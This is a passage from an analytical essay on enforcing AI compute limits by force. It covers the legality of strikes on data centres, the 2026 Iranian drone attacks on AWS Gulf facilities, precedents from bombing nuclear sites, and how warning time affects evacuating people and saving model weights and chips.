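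Breaking a compute treaty would not by itself make the violator a lawful target. Under the general law of treaties, a serious breach allows the other parties to suspend or end the agreement. They can also take countermeasures, such as withholding trade benefits, but these may not involve force. A country that never joined, like the one in Yudkowsky's example, has not breached the treaty at all.

A state may consent to foreign military action on its own territory, and members might give that consent in advance by treaty. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, lets the union intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. But lawyers dispute whether consent in an old treaty still counts when the present government objects, and obligations under the UN Charter take priority over those in other treaties. The provisions in the draft by Scher and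 colleagues would therefore have the strongest legal basis if the Security Council approved each use of force. The provisions could not take away the rights of non-members.

The legal status of the lower steps of MAIM's ladder is less clear. Many governments judge a cyber operation by its effects, so one that destroyed a building full of chips could count as a use of force, while one that only slowed a training run might not. The slowdown could still violate the other state's sovereignty. Spying is common in peacetime, and no treaty bans it in general.

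Governments sometimes use force without a good legal case, and no court or police force can reliably stop a powerful government from doing so. But an illegal attack makes it harder to get help from allies, including the use of their bases and airspace. It may also count as an armed attack under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which would give the state with the forbidden data centre a legal right to strike back.

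## What strikes on data centres and nuclear sites have achieved

The best-known attempts to stop a rival's forbidden technology project by bombing it are attacks on nuclear sites. Data centres became targets in March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged several of Amazon's in the Gulf. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, calls this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. The Gulf attacks are good evidence of how badly a few drones can disrupt a data centre, but the nuclear cases are better evidence of how a government responds to losing a site it considers vital.

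### What the drones hit

After American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February, Iran attacked targets across the Gulf. On 1 March, Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), reported that "objects" had struck a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. The fire department shut off the building's power, including its generators, according to the notice quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The Stack reported that AWS took nearly 36 hours after first reporting disruption to confirm that drones were responsible.

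The fullest notice from those days is copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). In it, AWS says that drones directly struck two of its facilities in the Emirates, and that a strike close to a third facility, in Bahrain, damaged that one too. Other accounts differ:

- RUSI attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a nearby strike.
- Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, writes that drones or missiles struck all three sites.
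- The Czech site Centrum.cz describes an internal Amazon document, obtained by Business Insider, that lists one direct and one indirect hit in Dubai.

AWS had the best access to the buildings, so its notice is probably the best source on what happened in Bahrain. The internal document leaves some doubt about the second site in the Emirates.

AWS reported structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from firefighting. According to Centrum.cz, the internal document listed 14 server racks out of service in the building that took the direct hit, and five more affected. That is a small number for a large data centre, but the undamaged servers could not simply keep running because the cooling had failed and water had entered the building.

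AWS evacuated staff from at least one location, PYMNTS reports. Its public notices mention no deaths or injuries.

The outages disrupted banking and payments. AWS divides each region into at least three zones so that the others can take over if one fails. The zones are physically separate but within 100 kilometres of one another, according to WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). This arrangement works well against a local fire or power cut, but the strikes in the Emirates impaired two of the three zones at once, and the remaining one could not replace both.

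### From a day to most of a year

Amazon's expectations for recovery got steadily worse. The table combines the early notices with later ones reported in Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026), Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026) and EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

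| Date in 2026 | Amazon's position |
|---|---|
| 2 March | Recovery in Bahrain will take at least a day |
| 3 March | Recovery in both countries will be prolonged |
| 30 April | Restoring both regions will take several months |
| 15 September | AWS cannot restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirates' three zones |
| Late October | Bahrain and parts of the Emirates are still out of service, with the next update on Bahrain due in early 2027 |

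Further attacks caused some of the delay. Drones disrupted the Bahrain region again in late March. At the start of April, a person familiar with the situation told the Financial Times that an Iranian strike had damaged AWS's operations there. *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) notes that Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's facility but did not name the company or give casualty figures. *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that by September AWS was saying the damage in Bahrain covered several zones and was more than its services could withstand. A notice on StatusGator's *Monitoring Dashboard* shows that the list of affected zones by then also included the one Emirates zone that had worked normally in March.

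The war also made repairs harder. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* noted during a truce that starting repairs was risky while fighting could resume, and that a chip shortage might make parts hard to get. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz slowed deliveries of heavy electrical and cooling equipment.

These eight months therefore don't measure how fast an owner could rebuild. Amazon could serve its customers from other countries and had good reason to wait for peace before installing expensive servers. A government in a hurry to finish a training run might accept more danger and repair the site sooner, though suppliers might refuse to sell it the parts.

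Most customers lost much less than Amazon did. AWS said in September that most had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company, moved its systems overnight and announced a full recovery the next day. Customers who had kept their only copy in Bahrain were much worse off. The database company MongoDB told its users in *Impaired Cluster Operations* that they had no way to recover such data.

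### How far the Gulf cases carry over

The Gulf sites were easy targets compared with a covert facility. Their locations were discoverable, and their fences, guards and cameras were meant to stop intruders, not strikes. None was hardened, and none is known to have been training a large model. The attacks show that an ordinary data centre is fragile, but they do not show whether an attacker could find a hidden one or damage one deep underground.

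Iran's aims also differed from an enforcer's. Its Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli armed forces were using these buildings. It suggests Iran wanted to harm the Gulf states, disrupt daily life and warn companies that work with the American military.

Iran's attacks have not so far stopped the Gulf from building AI data centres, if that was their aim. Soliman (2026) argued in May, in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, that they had failed to do so. EnterpriseAM reported that, by late October, work on more than $100 billion of major AI projects had continued without any broad stoppage, although insurance costs had risen sharply.

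However, the attacks have changed how companies build, in some ways that would make a compute limit harder to enforce. The Emirates are considering splitting a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus into a network of sites across the country. The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026) quotes an Oracle executive who said his company was reluctant to say where all its new Gulf data centres were, in case "bad actors" found them. The Washington Post's *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* reports one security company's estimate that protective walls and similar features add 5–7% to a site's cost. The company sells blast-proof panels, so it has an interest in making protection sound affordable.

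Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* reports that few companies are building underground yet. But if lawful owners start to hide and fortify their sites, secrecy and thick walls would no longer be much reason for suspicion. Outside researchers would also lose many of the announcements they now use to find data centres.

### What a training project loses and what it keeps

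An attack on a training site can destroy chips, transformers, cooling equipment and the building. Developers regularly save the state of a training run so that they can resume after a fault, and this saved progress may survive the attack. A full save is larger than the finished weights because it includes running averages that the training software uses to adjust each weight. At a typical 14 bytes per weight, a full save for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take up about nine terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. If the owner keeps a recent copy elsewhere, the only training progress lost is what was made since that copy.

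The owner also keeps the code, the training text, any spare chips at other sites, and the staff's knowledge, if the staff survive. Chips in undamaged racks may still work. Police who seize a site can remove those chips, but an air strike leaves them with the owner, who can move them to another building.

Replacing the heavy equipment can take longer than the training run. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks, about two and a half years, in the second quarter of 2025. An owner could avoid the wait by using generators, taking a transformer from another site, or moving into a building that already has a suitable power supply. These options are easier for a 1 MW facility than for a 100 MW one.

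Waiting times for chips vary more. In early 2024, analysts at UBS reported that the wait for Nvidia's AI chips had fallen from 8–11 months to 3–4 months. That October, analysts at Morgan Stanley reported that Nvidia had already sold the next 12 months' output of its new Blackwell chips. Those waits were for lawful customers, whereas the owner of a covert facility would have to buy through smugglers or divert chips from another use. A large, urgent order would also give an enforcer another chance to notice.

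Suppose an owner is using 10,000 H100s for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes 9.5 months, and an attack destroys all of the chips after six months. If another building with enough power is ready, the delay depends on two things, the saved copy and the supply of chips:

| Saved copy elsewhere | Replacement chips | Delay to the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 10,000 already in place | Almost none |
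| Yes | 5,000 already in place | 3.5 months |
| Yes | 10,000 after a 12-month wait | 12 months |
| No | 10,000 after a 12-month wait | 18 months |
| Yes | None available | Indefinite |

An attack therefore achieves most when the enforcer also controls the supply of chips, because the owner might then never finish, even with a perfect copy of the first six months' work. Otherwise, the delay could last only as long as it takes to install spare chips.

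The effect of an attack also depends on its timing. An attack during construction might destroy a building but leave its chips untouched in a warehouse. An attack after the training run has finished comes too late if the weights have left the site. The period in which an attack would both destroy the chips and prevent the run from finishing soon may last only a few months, or 29 days for a site with 1,000 H100s and a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

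### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Three attacks on nuclear sites are the usual precedents for stopping a weapons programme by force. Each attack destroyed or badly damaged its main targets, but the effects on the programmes varied greatly.

| Attack | Estimates of the delay | What the programme did next |
|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, June 1981 | From none to almost ten years | Continued in secret, on a larger scale and by another method |
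| Al Kibar, Syria, September 2007 | Apparently permanent | Not known to have resumed |
| Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, Iran, June 2025 | From a few months to "many years" | Shut inspectors out of the bombed sites and kept building a deeper one |

#### Osirak

Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it had started operating. It is unclear whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb. Supporters of the attack point out that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began almost ten years later. But Iraq might not have built one by then even with the reactor, because French technicians were working there and international inspectors would have been watching for any diversion of fuel.

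The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *The Osirak Fallacy* (2006) that there was no evidence the attack had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme, and that it might even have sped the programme up. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer similarly found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make a weapon without having firmly decided to build one. The attack, she found, led Saddam Hussein to begin a determined secret programme based on uranium enrichment, which needs no reactor. Dan Reiter reported in a 2005 article that the programme grew after the attack from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

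The new programme was also much harder to find than the well-known site Israel had destroyed in 1981. According to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey*, the American target list contained two nuclear sites when the war began in January 1991. Inspectors later found more than 20. The bombing left much of the programme standing, and inspectors dismantled it after Iraq's defeat gave them access.

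#### Al Kibar

The Syrian case is the most encouraging for an enforcer, and the closest parallel to a covert training facility. Syria had disguised a reactor as an ordinary building in the eastern desert. American officials later said that construction had begun in 2001, so the project stayed hidden for several years. In 2007, Israeli agents reportedly confirmed what the building was by copying photographs from a Syrian official's computer. Israel bombed it that September, before the reactor had started operating.

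Syria denied that the building was a reactor, cleared the site and put up a new building there. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that the original building had very likely been a reactor. Syria is not known to have built another. Der Spiegel reported in 2015 that there might be a secret underground site near the Lebanese border, but nobody has publicly confirmed this.

The dispute is mainly about how close Syria was to a weapon. American intelligence agencies were highly confident that the site was a reactor but had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, partly because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. The effect of the attack is also hard to separate from that of later events. Syria had relied on North Korean help, and its civil war began less than four years after the bombing.

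#### Iran in June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear programme on 13 June 2025 and killed more than a dozen of its scientists. American aircraft attacked the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. President Trump said the attack had "obliterated" them. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that the strikes had delayed the programme by a few months. Israel's atomic energy commission said "many years," and in July the Pentagon's spokesman said one to two years.

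The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that Iran could have some centrifuges enriching uranium again within months. Rebuilding the whole programme would take much longer, so he and the Pentagon could both be right. The longest estimates came from governments that had carried out the attacks.

The largest uncertainty was about enriched uranium that may have survived. Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Inspectors could no longer confirm where it was, because Iran had suspended cooperation. Satellite images later in 2025 showed continued work on a tunnel complex near Natanz that may be deeper than Fordow. Iran did not appear to have resumed enrichment by the end of the year, so there is stronger evidence of secrecy and tunnelling than of a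 faster programme.

Nobody will know how long the June attacks alone would have delayed Iran's nuclear programme, because the United States and Israel attacked again eight months later. The second war suggests that they did not think the first had been enough.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A data centre is easier to damage than a buried enrichment plant, since water or a power failure can stop it, but the model weights it produces are much harder to destroy than enriched uranium. Iran's enriched uranium exists in one set of containers, and whoever finds them can remove it. Weights can be copied, so an enforcer who destroyed one copy would not know how many others remained.

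Chips, the scarce part of a training site, are also easier to move and replace than the reactors at Osirak and Al Kibar. Companies sell chips by the million for ordinary work, so a government that loses 10,000 might take replacements from its own cloud companies, whereas one that loses a reactor needs years and specialised suppliers to replace it. Only a chip registry or a supplier's boycott would make the losses comparable.

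Delay is also worth less against AI than against a nuclear programme, because algorithms keep improving. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, an owner who lost two-thirds of the chips could wait a year and then train an equally capable model on the remaining third in the original time. The amount of uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't fall at anything like that rate.

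A year's delay is still long compared with a training run. It could give governments time to negotiate, find other sites or cut off the supply of chips. A state that depends on smuggled chips and has one hidden site would be much like Syria, and might give up after losing the site. A state that makes its own chips and has thousands of trained engineers is more like Iraq after 1981 or Iran after 2025, and could respond to an attack by spreading its next project over more sites and hiding them better.

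## Warning and evacuation before a strike

Staff can leave a data centre much faster than its owner can remove the chips, transformers and cooling equipment. An attacker could therefore announce a strike, give people time to get out, and still destroy nearly all the hardware. But the owner could use the same time to copy the model, move chips, bring in air defences or give up the project.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

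International law has separate rules for when a state may use force and what it may target. The rules on targets bind both the attacker and the defender, even if the attacker had no right to use force. The main ones are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. China has joined it. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, but customary law binds them to much the same rules.

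Article 52 allows attacks only on military objectives. An object qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it would, in the circumstances at the time, give the attacker a definite military advantage. Every other object is civilian. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies this test to data centres. A data centre would make an effective contribution if it stored military intelligence or ran military AI. A contract between its owner and an army would not be enough, because the data centre itself has to serve the army. Planned future use counts, but past use does not.

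This test doesn't refer to compute limits. If a company secretly trained a commercial model, its data centre would normally be a civilian object, however many FLOP the training used. Bombing it would then be unlawful even if a warning had let everyone leave, because a warning doesn't change the building's legal status. An enforcer would have a better case if armed forces ran the site or planned to use the model. A fear that somebody might one day use the model as a weapon would probably be too speculative to justify a strike.

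The Intercept asked Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, about an Amazon data centre in Indiana with 500,000 chips. Anthropic built its Claude model partly there, and American forces reportedly used Claude to speed up their air strikes on Iran. Kalpouzos said that past training would not determine whether the site was a lawful target, but that it could become one if it was currently training a model in military use. So an enforcer's legal case may be stronger during a training run than after it.

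The attacker also has to know what the building is. The prevailing view is that an attacker who is in doubt must presume an object is civilian. *Just Security* points out that nobody may attack a site to find out what it does, which is roughly the purpose Iranian state television gave for the strikes on Amazon. The law sets no percentage for sufficient certainty, but the probabilities in the earlier example of 10,000 buildings seem too low. Satellite images and power records left a 15% chance that a listed building was the covert site, and a refused inspection raised this to about 45%.

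### Civilians who depend on the site

A data centre can serve an army and a hospital at the same time. Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a military objective is unlawful if the attacker expects civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers hold two views about a building that serves both:

- The United States and Israel treat a building that cannot be attacked in parts as one military objective. The attacker need not count damage to the civilian servers inside it.
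- The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says the attacker must count those servers, and must look for ways to spare them.

On both views, the attacker has to count civilians who may die in or near the building and consider foreseeable indirect harm, such as patients who would die because a hospital lost its records. Inconvenience, such as losing access to a banking app, does not count.

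A site used only to train a forbidden model has few outside users, so destroying it would do little indirect harm. An owner might increase that harm by hiding the chips inside an ordinary commercial data centre. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) advises technology companies in war zones to publicise the civilian nature of their sites and the harm an attack would cause, because attackers must take such harm into account. The owner of a covert facility couldn't do this without revealing it, but would have good reason to do so once someone else had exposed the facility.

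### What lawyers made of the Gulf attacks

The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres gave lawyers their first real case to analyse. Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, call the strikes likely war crimes. They found no sign that anyone was using the buildings for military AI or planned to. They add that even military use might not have made the attack lawful, since a drone can't hit only the military servers in a shared building.

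*Just Security* agrees that the strikes were illegal if the sites had no present or near-certain future military use, but says that too little is publicly known for a definitive judgement. It also accepts that military use could make a whole shared building a lawful target. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, described this to *The Intercept* as the dominant view. SMEX, a digital-rights group, says that data centres should not be lawful targets at all, but it wants governments and operators to separate military from civilian computing to keep data centres from becoming lawful targets.

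The lawyers disagree more about what the law would have allowed if the buildings had been serving an army than about what happened. Moffet and Travers support their stricter answer partly with a rule for cyberattacks, where an attacker may be able to disable one server and spare the next. The rule is a weaker guide to bombing, but it is a reason to try a cyberattack first.

American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March, including one reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guards. Moffet and Travers thought there was too little information to judge those strikes. A strike on a covert facility that an army ran in its own building would raise fewer questions, because the facility would have no civilian customers.

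### The duty to warn

Article 57 requires an attacker to give "effective advance warning" of attacks that may affect civilians, "unless circumstances do not permit". Military lawyers generally accept that the exception covers attacks that would fail without surprise. Whether it covers a strike on a training site depends on what the attacker is trying to destroy. An hour's notice would do little to hinder an attack meant to destroy the chips, unless the site has air defences that the attacker could defeat by surprise. But it could ruin an attack meant to destroy the only copy of a model, so the attacker would then have a better argument for giving no warning.

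The duty is to warn civilians, and a message to the owner alone may not reach them. An owner who has kept the site secret might not pass the message on, or might order the staff to stay and save the equipment. A warning would have to reach the people in the building, tell them when to leave and how far to go, and come early enough for them to get there.

Most of the staff would be civilians. Hickey and colleagues note that an aggressive opponent might claim that engineers who refine AI models for selecting military targets are taking a direct part in the fighting, and so lose their protection while they do it. Lawyers dispute how broadly that argument applies, and it would not cover technicians, cleaners or neighbours. People who ignore a warning also keep their protection, so the attacker must still count them when judging proportionality.

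### What can leave, and how fast

People can leave the site faster than anything else there can be moved. A data centre has few staff for its size, and they are awake, on shift, and have fire alarms and evacuation drills. Most could be outside within minutes and a safe distance away within the hour.

The model comes next. The time it takes to send a file out of the building is:

time = size of the file in bits / speed of the connection

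A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes (TB). Copying it over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 27 minutes. The full training state, at 14 bytes per weight, is 14 TB and takes about three hours. At 100 gigabits per second, the weights take under 3 minutes and the full training state under 19 minutes. Even if the connection is cut beforehand, an employee could copy the weights to a fast portable drive in less than half an hour and carry it out.

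Chips take longer to move because somebody has to unplug and lift them. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms. If two people need half an hour to disconnect one and load it on a lorry, 20 such pairs working around the clock would clear a site of 1,000 chips in about three hours, one of 10,000 in 31 hours and one of 100,000 in 13 days. These figures are rough, and a panicked crew would probably break some of the equipment. Nobody can move the building, its substation or its large cooling plant even in 13 days.

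For a site with 10,000 H100s, a 10-gigabit connection and a trillion-weight model, different lengths of notice would protect the following:

| Notice | People | Model | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Most of the staff, if the warning reaches them at once | Up to 0.75 TB, less than half the weights | None |
| 1 hour | The staff and close neighbours | All the weights, but not the full training state | About 300, if crews risk staying |
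| 4 hours | The same, with time to search the building | The full training state | About 1,300 |
| 2 days | Everyone nearby, including people who need help to move | Everything | All |
| 2 weeks or more | The same, and outside customers can move their data | Everything | All, with some already installed elsewhere |

A strike with an hour's notice could spare the people and still destroy nearly all of the chips, but it would not destroy the model. A strike two days after the warning would hit an empty building, which might still take years to replace if the owner had to wait for new electrical transformers.

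The Gulf attacks are a rough test of how much data people can save when they have weeks to move it. According to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, most of Amazon's Bahrain customers moved their work elsewhere between the first damage in March 2026 and the April disruption that took the whole cloud region offline. The rest lost any data they had kept only there.

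### What surprise is worth

A developer who regularly saves copies of a training run at another site can keep the model even if a strike comes without warning. A surprise strike destroys the training progress only if the developer kept every copy at the targeted site, either through carelessness or for secrecy.

In the earlier example of an attack on 10,000 H100s, with replacement chips a year away, the delay was 12 months with a saved copy and 18 without. A surprise attack therefore gains at most six months. If the attacker thinks there is an 80% chance that a copy exists elsewhere, the average gain is 20% of six months, or just over one month. The attacker would have to weigh that month against the lives of the people in the building.

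Warning the staff also preserves their expertise, which some attackers have wanted to destroy. Israel, for example, deliberately killed Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025. An enforcer who warned the staff would give up this way of slowing a project, but most such scientists would be civilians, whom it is illegal to target.

### What happened when attackers gave notice

Attackers have sometimes given warning of a strike on a single building. In May 2021 an Israeli officer telephoned the owner of a 12-storey tower in Gaza that housed the Associated Press and Al Jazeera, and gave him an hour to empty it. The owner asked for ten more minutes so that journalists could fetch their equipment, but the officer refused. Everyone got out with what they could carry, and the air force then destroyed the building.

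Israel also gave a warning before it bombed the Arak heavy-water reactor in Iran on the morning of 19 June 2025. Earlier that morning, its armed forces had posted a satellite picture of the reactor, circled in red, and told people to leave the area. Iranian state television said the site had been empty. The reactor was unfinished and contained no nuclear material, so Iran had little to remove. A data centre under construction would be a similar target if its chips had not yet been delivered.

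Fordow shows how an owner may respond to a longer and vaguer warning. The United States did not announce its strike of 22 June 2025 and used decoy aircraft to preserve surprise, but Israel had been bombing Iran for nine days and President Trump had said publicly that he might join in. Satellite images from 19 June show 16 cargo lorries on the road to the underground plant. By the next day, most had moved about a kilometre away, and bulldozers and other lorries were at the entrance.

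Nobody outside Iran knows for certain what the vehicles were doing. An Iranian source told Reuters that Iran had moved most of the highly enriched uranium out of Fordow before the strike. Trump said the crews were covering the shafts with concrete and had taken nothing out. Grossi, of the International Atomic Energy Agency, later said he believed most of Iran's stock was still at the bombed sites. The servers at a site with 10,000 H100s weigh about 160 tonnes, so sixteen lorries could carry them all. An enforcer watching such a convoy would face the same dispute about what it was carrying.

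Iran gave more precise notice the following day, before it fired missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. A regional source told Reuters that Iran had informed Washington through two diplomatic channels hours in advance. Qatar closed its airspace, and the United States had already moved most of its aircraft off the base. Air defences shot down nearly all the missiles, one hit a communications dome, and nobody died. Trump publicly thanked Iran for the notice, and a ceasefire began within a day. But Iran was retaliating, and it seems to have wanted to display force more than to destroy the base. An enforcer who needs to destroy the target could not accept losing nearly every missile to air defences.

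### Iran's warnings to technology companies

In 2026 Iran issued broader warnings, some aimed at companies that own data centres. In mid-March the Revolutionary Guards threatened 15 American companies in the region, including Amazon Web Services, and told people living near industrial plants with American shareholders to leave, according to The Nation Thailand's *IRGC warns US companies of possible attacks, names 15 targets* (2026).

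On 31 March the Guards named 18 companies, among them Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Oracle. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IRGC Threatens 18 US Firms as Middle East Conflict Deepens* quotes their statement, which said the companies should expect "the destruction of their relevant units" for every assassination in Iran, starting at 8 p.m. Tehran time on 1 April. The statement advised employees to leave their workplaces at once. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* reported that residents within a kilometre were also told to leave. Two of the companies, G42 and Spire Solutions, are based in the United Arab Emirates, although most reports described the companies as American.

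Iran attacked before its own deadline. More than six hours before it, *Iran Hits Bahrain Site Hosting Amazon Web Services In First Strike* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported an attack on a Bahraini telecoms building that hosts Amazon equipment. Amazon was not one of the 18 companies, according to the list published by GDN Online. Anyone in the building who had relied on the new warning would still have been at work. Bahrain's interior ministry reported no injuries.

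The Guards later claimed they had struck an Oracle data centre in Dubai and destroyed Amazon's in Bahrain. bne IntelliNews reported both claims in *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* but could not verify either.

The statement of 31 March was a poor evacuation notice. It listed companies with offices in many places instead of identifying buildings, it depended on future assassinations, and it had no end date. A company that could empty one office for an afternoon can't send all its staff in the Gulf home indefinitely. The statement makes more sense as a threat meant to stop the assassinations.

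Iran was more specific about Stargate, a $30 billion AI data centre in Abu Dhabi backed by OpenAI and others. In early April a senior officer released a video showing the site and threatening its "complete and utter annihilation" if the United States went ahead with attacks on Iranian civilian infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). A ceasefire began within days, and Iran does not appear to have attacked the site. Since the United States may never have carried out the attacks Iran warned against, it is unclear from the outcome whether Iran was bluffing or whether the threat influenced Washington.

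### Whether warnings have saved lives in Gaza and Lebanon

Gaza and Lebanon should provide the best evidence on whether warnings save lives, because Israel has issued more warnings before air strikes than any other state. But investigators have mostly studied cases in which civilians died, and no study appears to have measured how many deaths the warnings prevented. Such a study would have to compare similar strikes with and without warnings, which is difficult if an army warns mainly where it expects many civilians or has time to warn them.

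The available investigations show how warnings fail. A United Nations commission examined 15 strikes on homes in Gaza in 2014 that killed 216 people. Before some of these strikes, the Israeli air force dropped a small munition on the roof as a warning, but the commission found that residents did not always understand it or have enough time to leave. Amnesty International reviewed Israel's 2024 warnings to residents of Beirut's southern suburbs. It found that some were issued on social media at night, less than half an hour before the strikes, with maps that showed a smaller danger area than the text described.

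An isolated data centre would avoid many of these problems. Nobody sleeps there, the staff know one another, and they would have no children or elderly relatives to carry downstairs. The 1,000-chip site in a rented city building is harder to evacuate safely because it may be next to a clinic or a block of flats. The enforcer would have to warn all the neighbours, who might not know the site was there.

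### Time to comply

A longer deadline gives the owner a chance to avoid the strike by admitting inspectors, shutting down or surrendering the chips. It also gives an innocent owner a last chance to prove it. Suppose an enforcer is 45% sure of a building after its owner has refused an inspection, and then threatens to destroy it in three days unless inspectors get in. Assume that 90% of innocent owners give way, as most would rather reveal a trade secret than lose the building, and that 20% of guilty ones do. If the owner still refuses, the chance that the enforcer has the right building is:

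0.45 × 0.8 / (0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.1) = 87%

Inspectors would get into nearly six in ten such buildings without an attack, and the enforcer would be far less likely to bomb an innocent one. The percentages are invented, and a government hiding other military secrets may refuse inspection whatever the threat. Still, the government's response to a warning gives the enforcer extra evidence that an unannounced strike can't.

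Ultimatums do not reliably make states comply. In spring 2025 Trump gave Iran 60 days to reach a nuclear agreement. Talks produced no agreement, and Israel attacked on the 61st day. Giving way in public is humiliating, and a government may fear that one concession will bring further demands. A private message with the same deadline leaves it room to comply and call the decision its own. But other governments and the people in the facility would not hear a private message, so the enforcer would still need to warn publicly before any strike.

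### Time to prepare

An owner who doesn't intend to comply can use the warning period to prepare defences. The Emirates have had months to consider Iran's threats. According to NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears*, which cites Reuters, officials there are considering missile and drone interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and underground or mountain sites for the most sensitive data. Work on the first phase of Stargate continued meanwhile. Three days is too short to build a mountain bunker, but an army could bring mobile air defences to a site in that time.

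A warning could also give the owner time to bring civilians into the facility to deter the strike. In 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq held hundreds of foreigners at strategic sites to discourage bombing, and released them before the war began. International law forbids using human shields, but the attacker would still have to consider the deaths of any civilians inside. The risk is small with an hour's notice, which leaves little time to move people in, but it is real with a week's notice.

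Repeated threats become less credible if the attacker does not carry them out. Iran made another one in November 2026, when Mohsen Rezaei, its top security official, told CNN that Iran could attack American-linked data centres in the region if Trump resumed the war. According to International Business Times UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*, he named no sites and did not say that anyone had ordered an attack. Stephen (2026), in *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare*, points out that Rezaei gave no evidence that Iran could do the damage he predicted. Employees who have gone home for several attacks that never came may ignore the next warning. An enforcer that set a deadline and let it pass would endanger those people and damage its own credibility, but an enforcer determined never to back down could bomb a building after new evidence had cleared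 it.

The other government may also see a warning as the start of a war. It would know that an attack was coming but not whether it would be limited to one building, so it might disperse its forces, put its missiles on alert, or attack the aircraft before they take off. An enforcer could reduce this danger by naming the single target, the time and the condition for calling off the strike, and by keeping a direct line open. This would work only if the other side believed the message, which would be hardest between two nuclear powers already close to fighting.

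### Choosing how much notice to give

An enforcer has three broad options:

| | Public ultimatum | Short warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Days to weeks | About an hour | None |
| People | Safe, unless the owner brings in shields | Nearly all safe | Many may die |
| Model | Saved | Weights probably saved | Saved if a copy is elsewhere |
| Chips | Saved at small sites, mostly lost at very large ones if the deadline is a few days | Nearly all destroyed | Nearly all destroyed |
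| Chance to comply | Good | Almost none | None |
| Main danger for the attacker | Stronger defences or a first strike by the other side | Air defences on alert | Killing innocent people at the wrong site |

A sensible deadline depends on the size of the site. At a site with 100,000 H100s, the 20 crews in the earlier estimate could remove only about 15% of the chips in two days, so an enforcer could give the operator two days to comply and still destroy most of the hardware. The chips also have to stop training before the crews can load them onto a lorry. At a site with 1,000 chips, the crews could remove them all in three hours, which leaves time to evacuate people but not to negotiate.

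An enforcer could combine an ultimatum with a short warning. It would demand entry by a deadline, watch the exits, and give a separate hour's notice before any attack. If lorries began to leave, it could attack sooner, as long as it still gave people an hour to evacuate. This would fail against a well-defended site that only a surprise attack could reach, or against a state willing to go to war over the destruction of one building.
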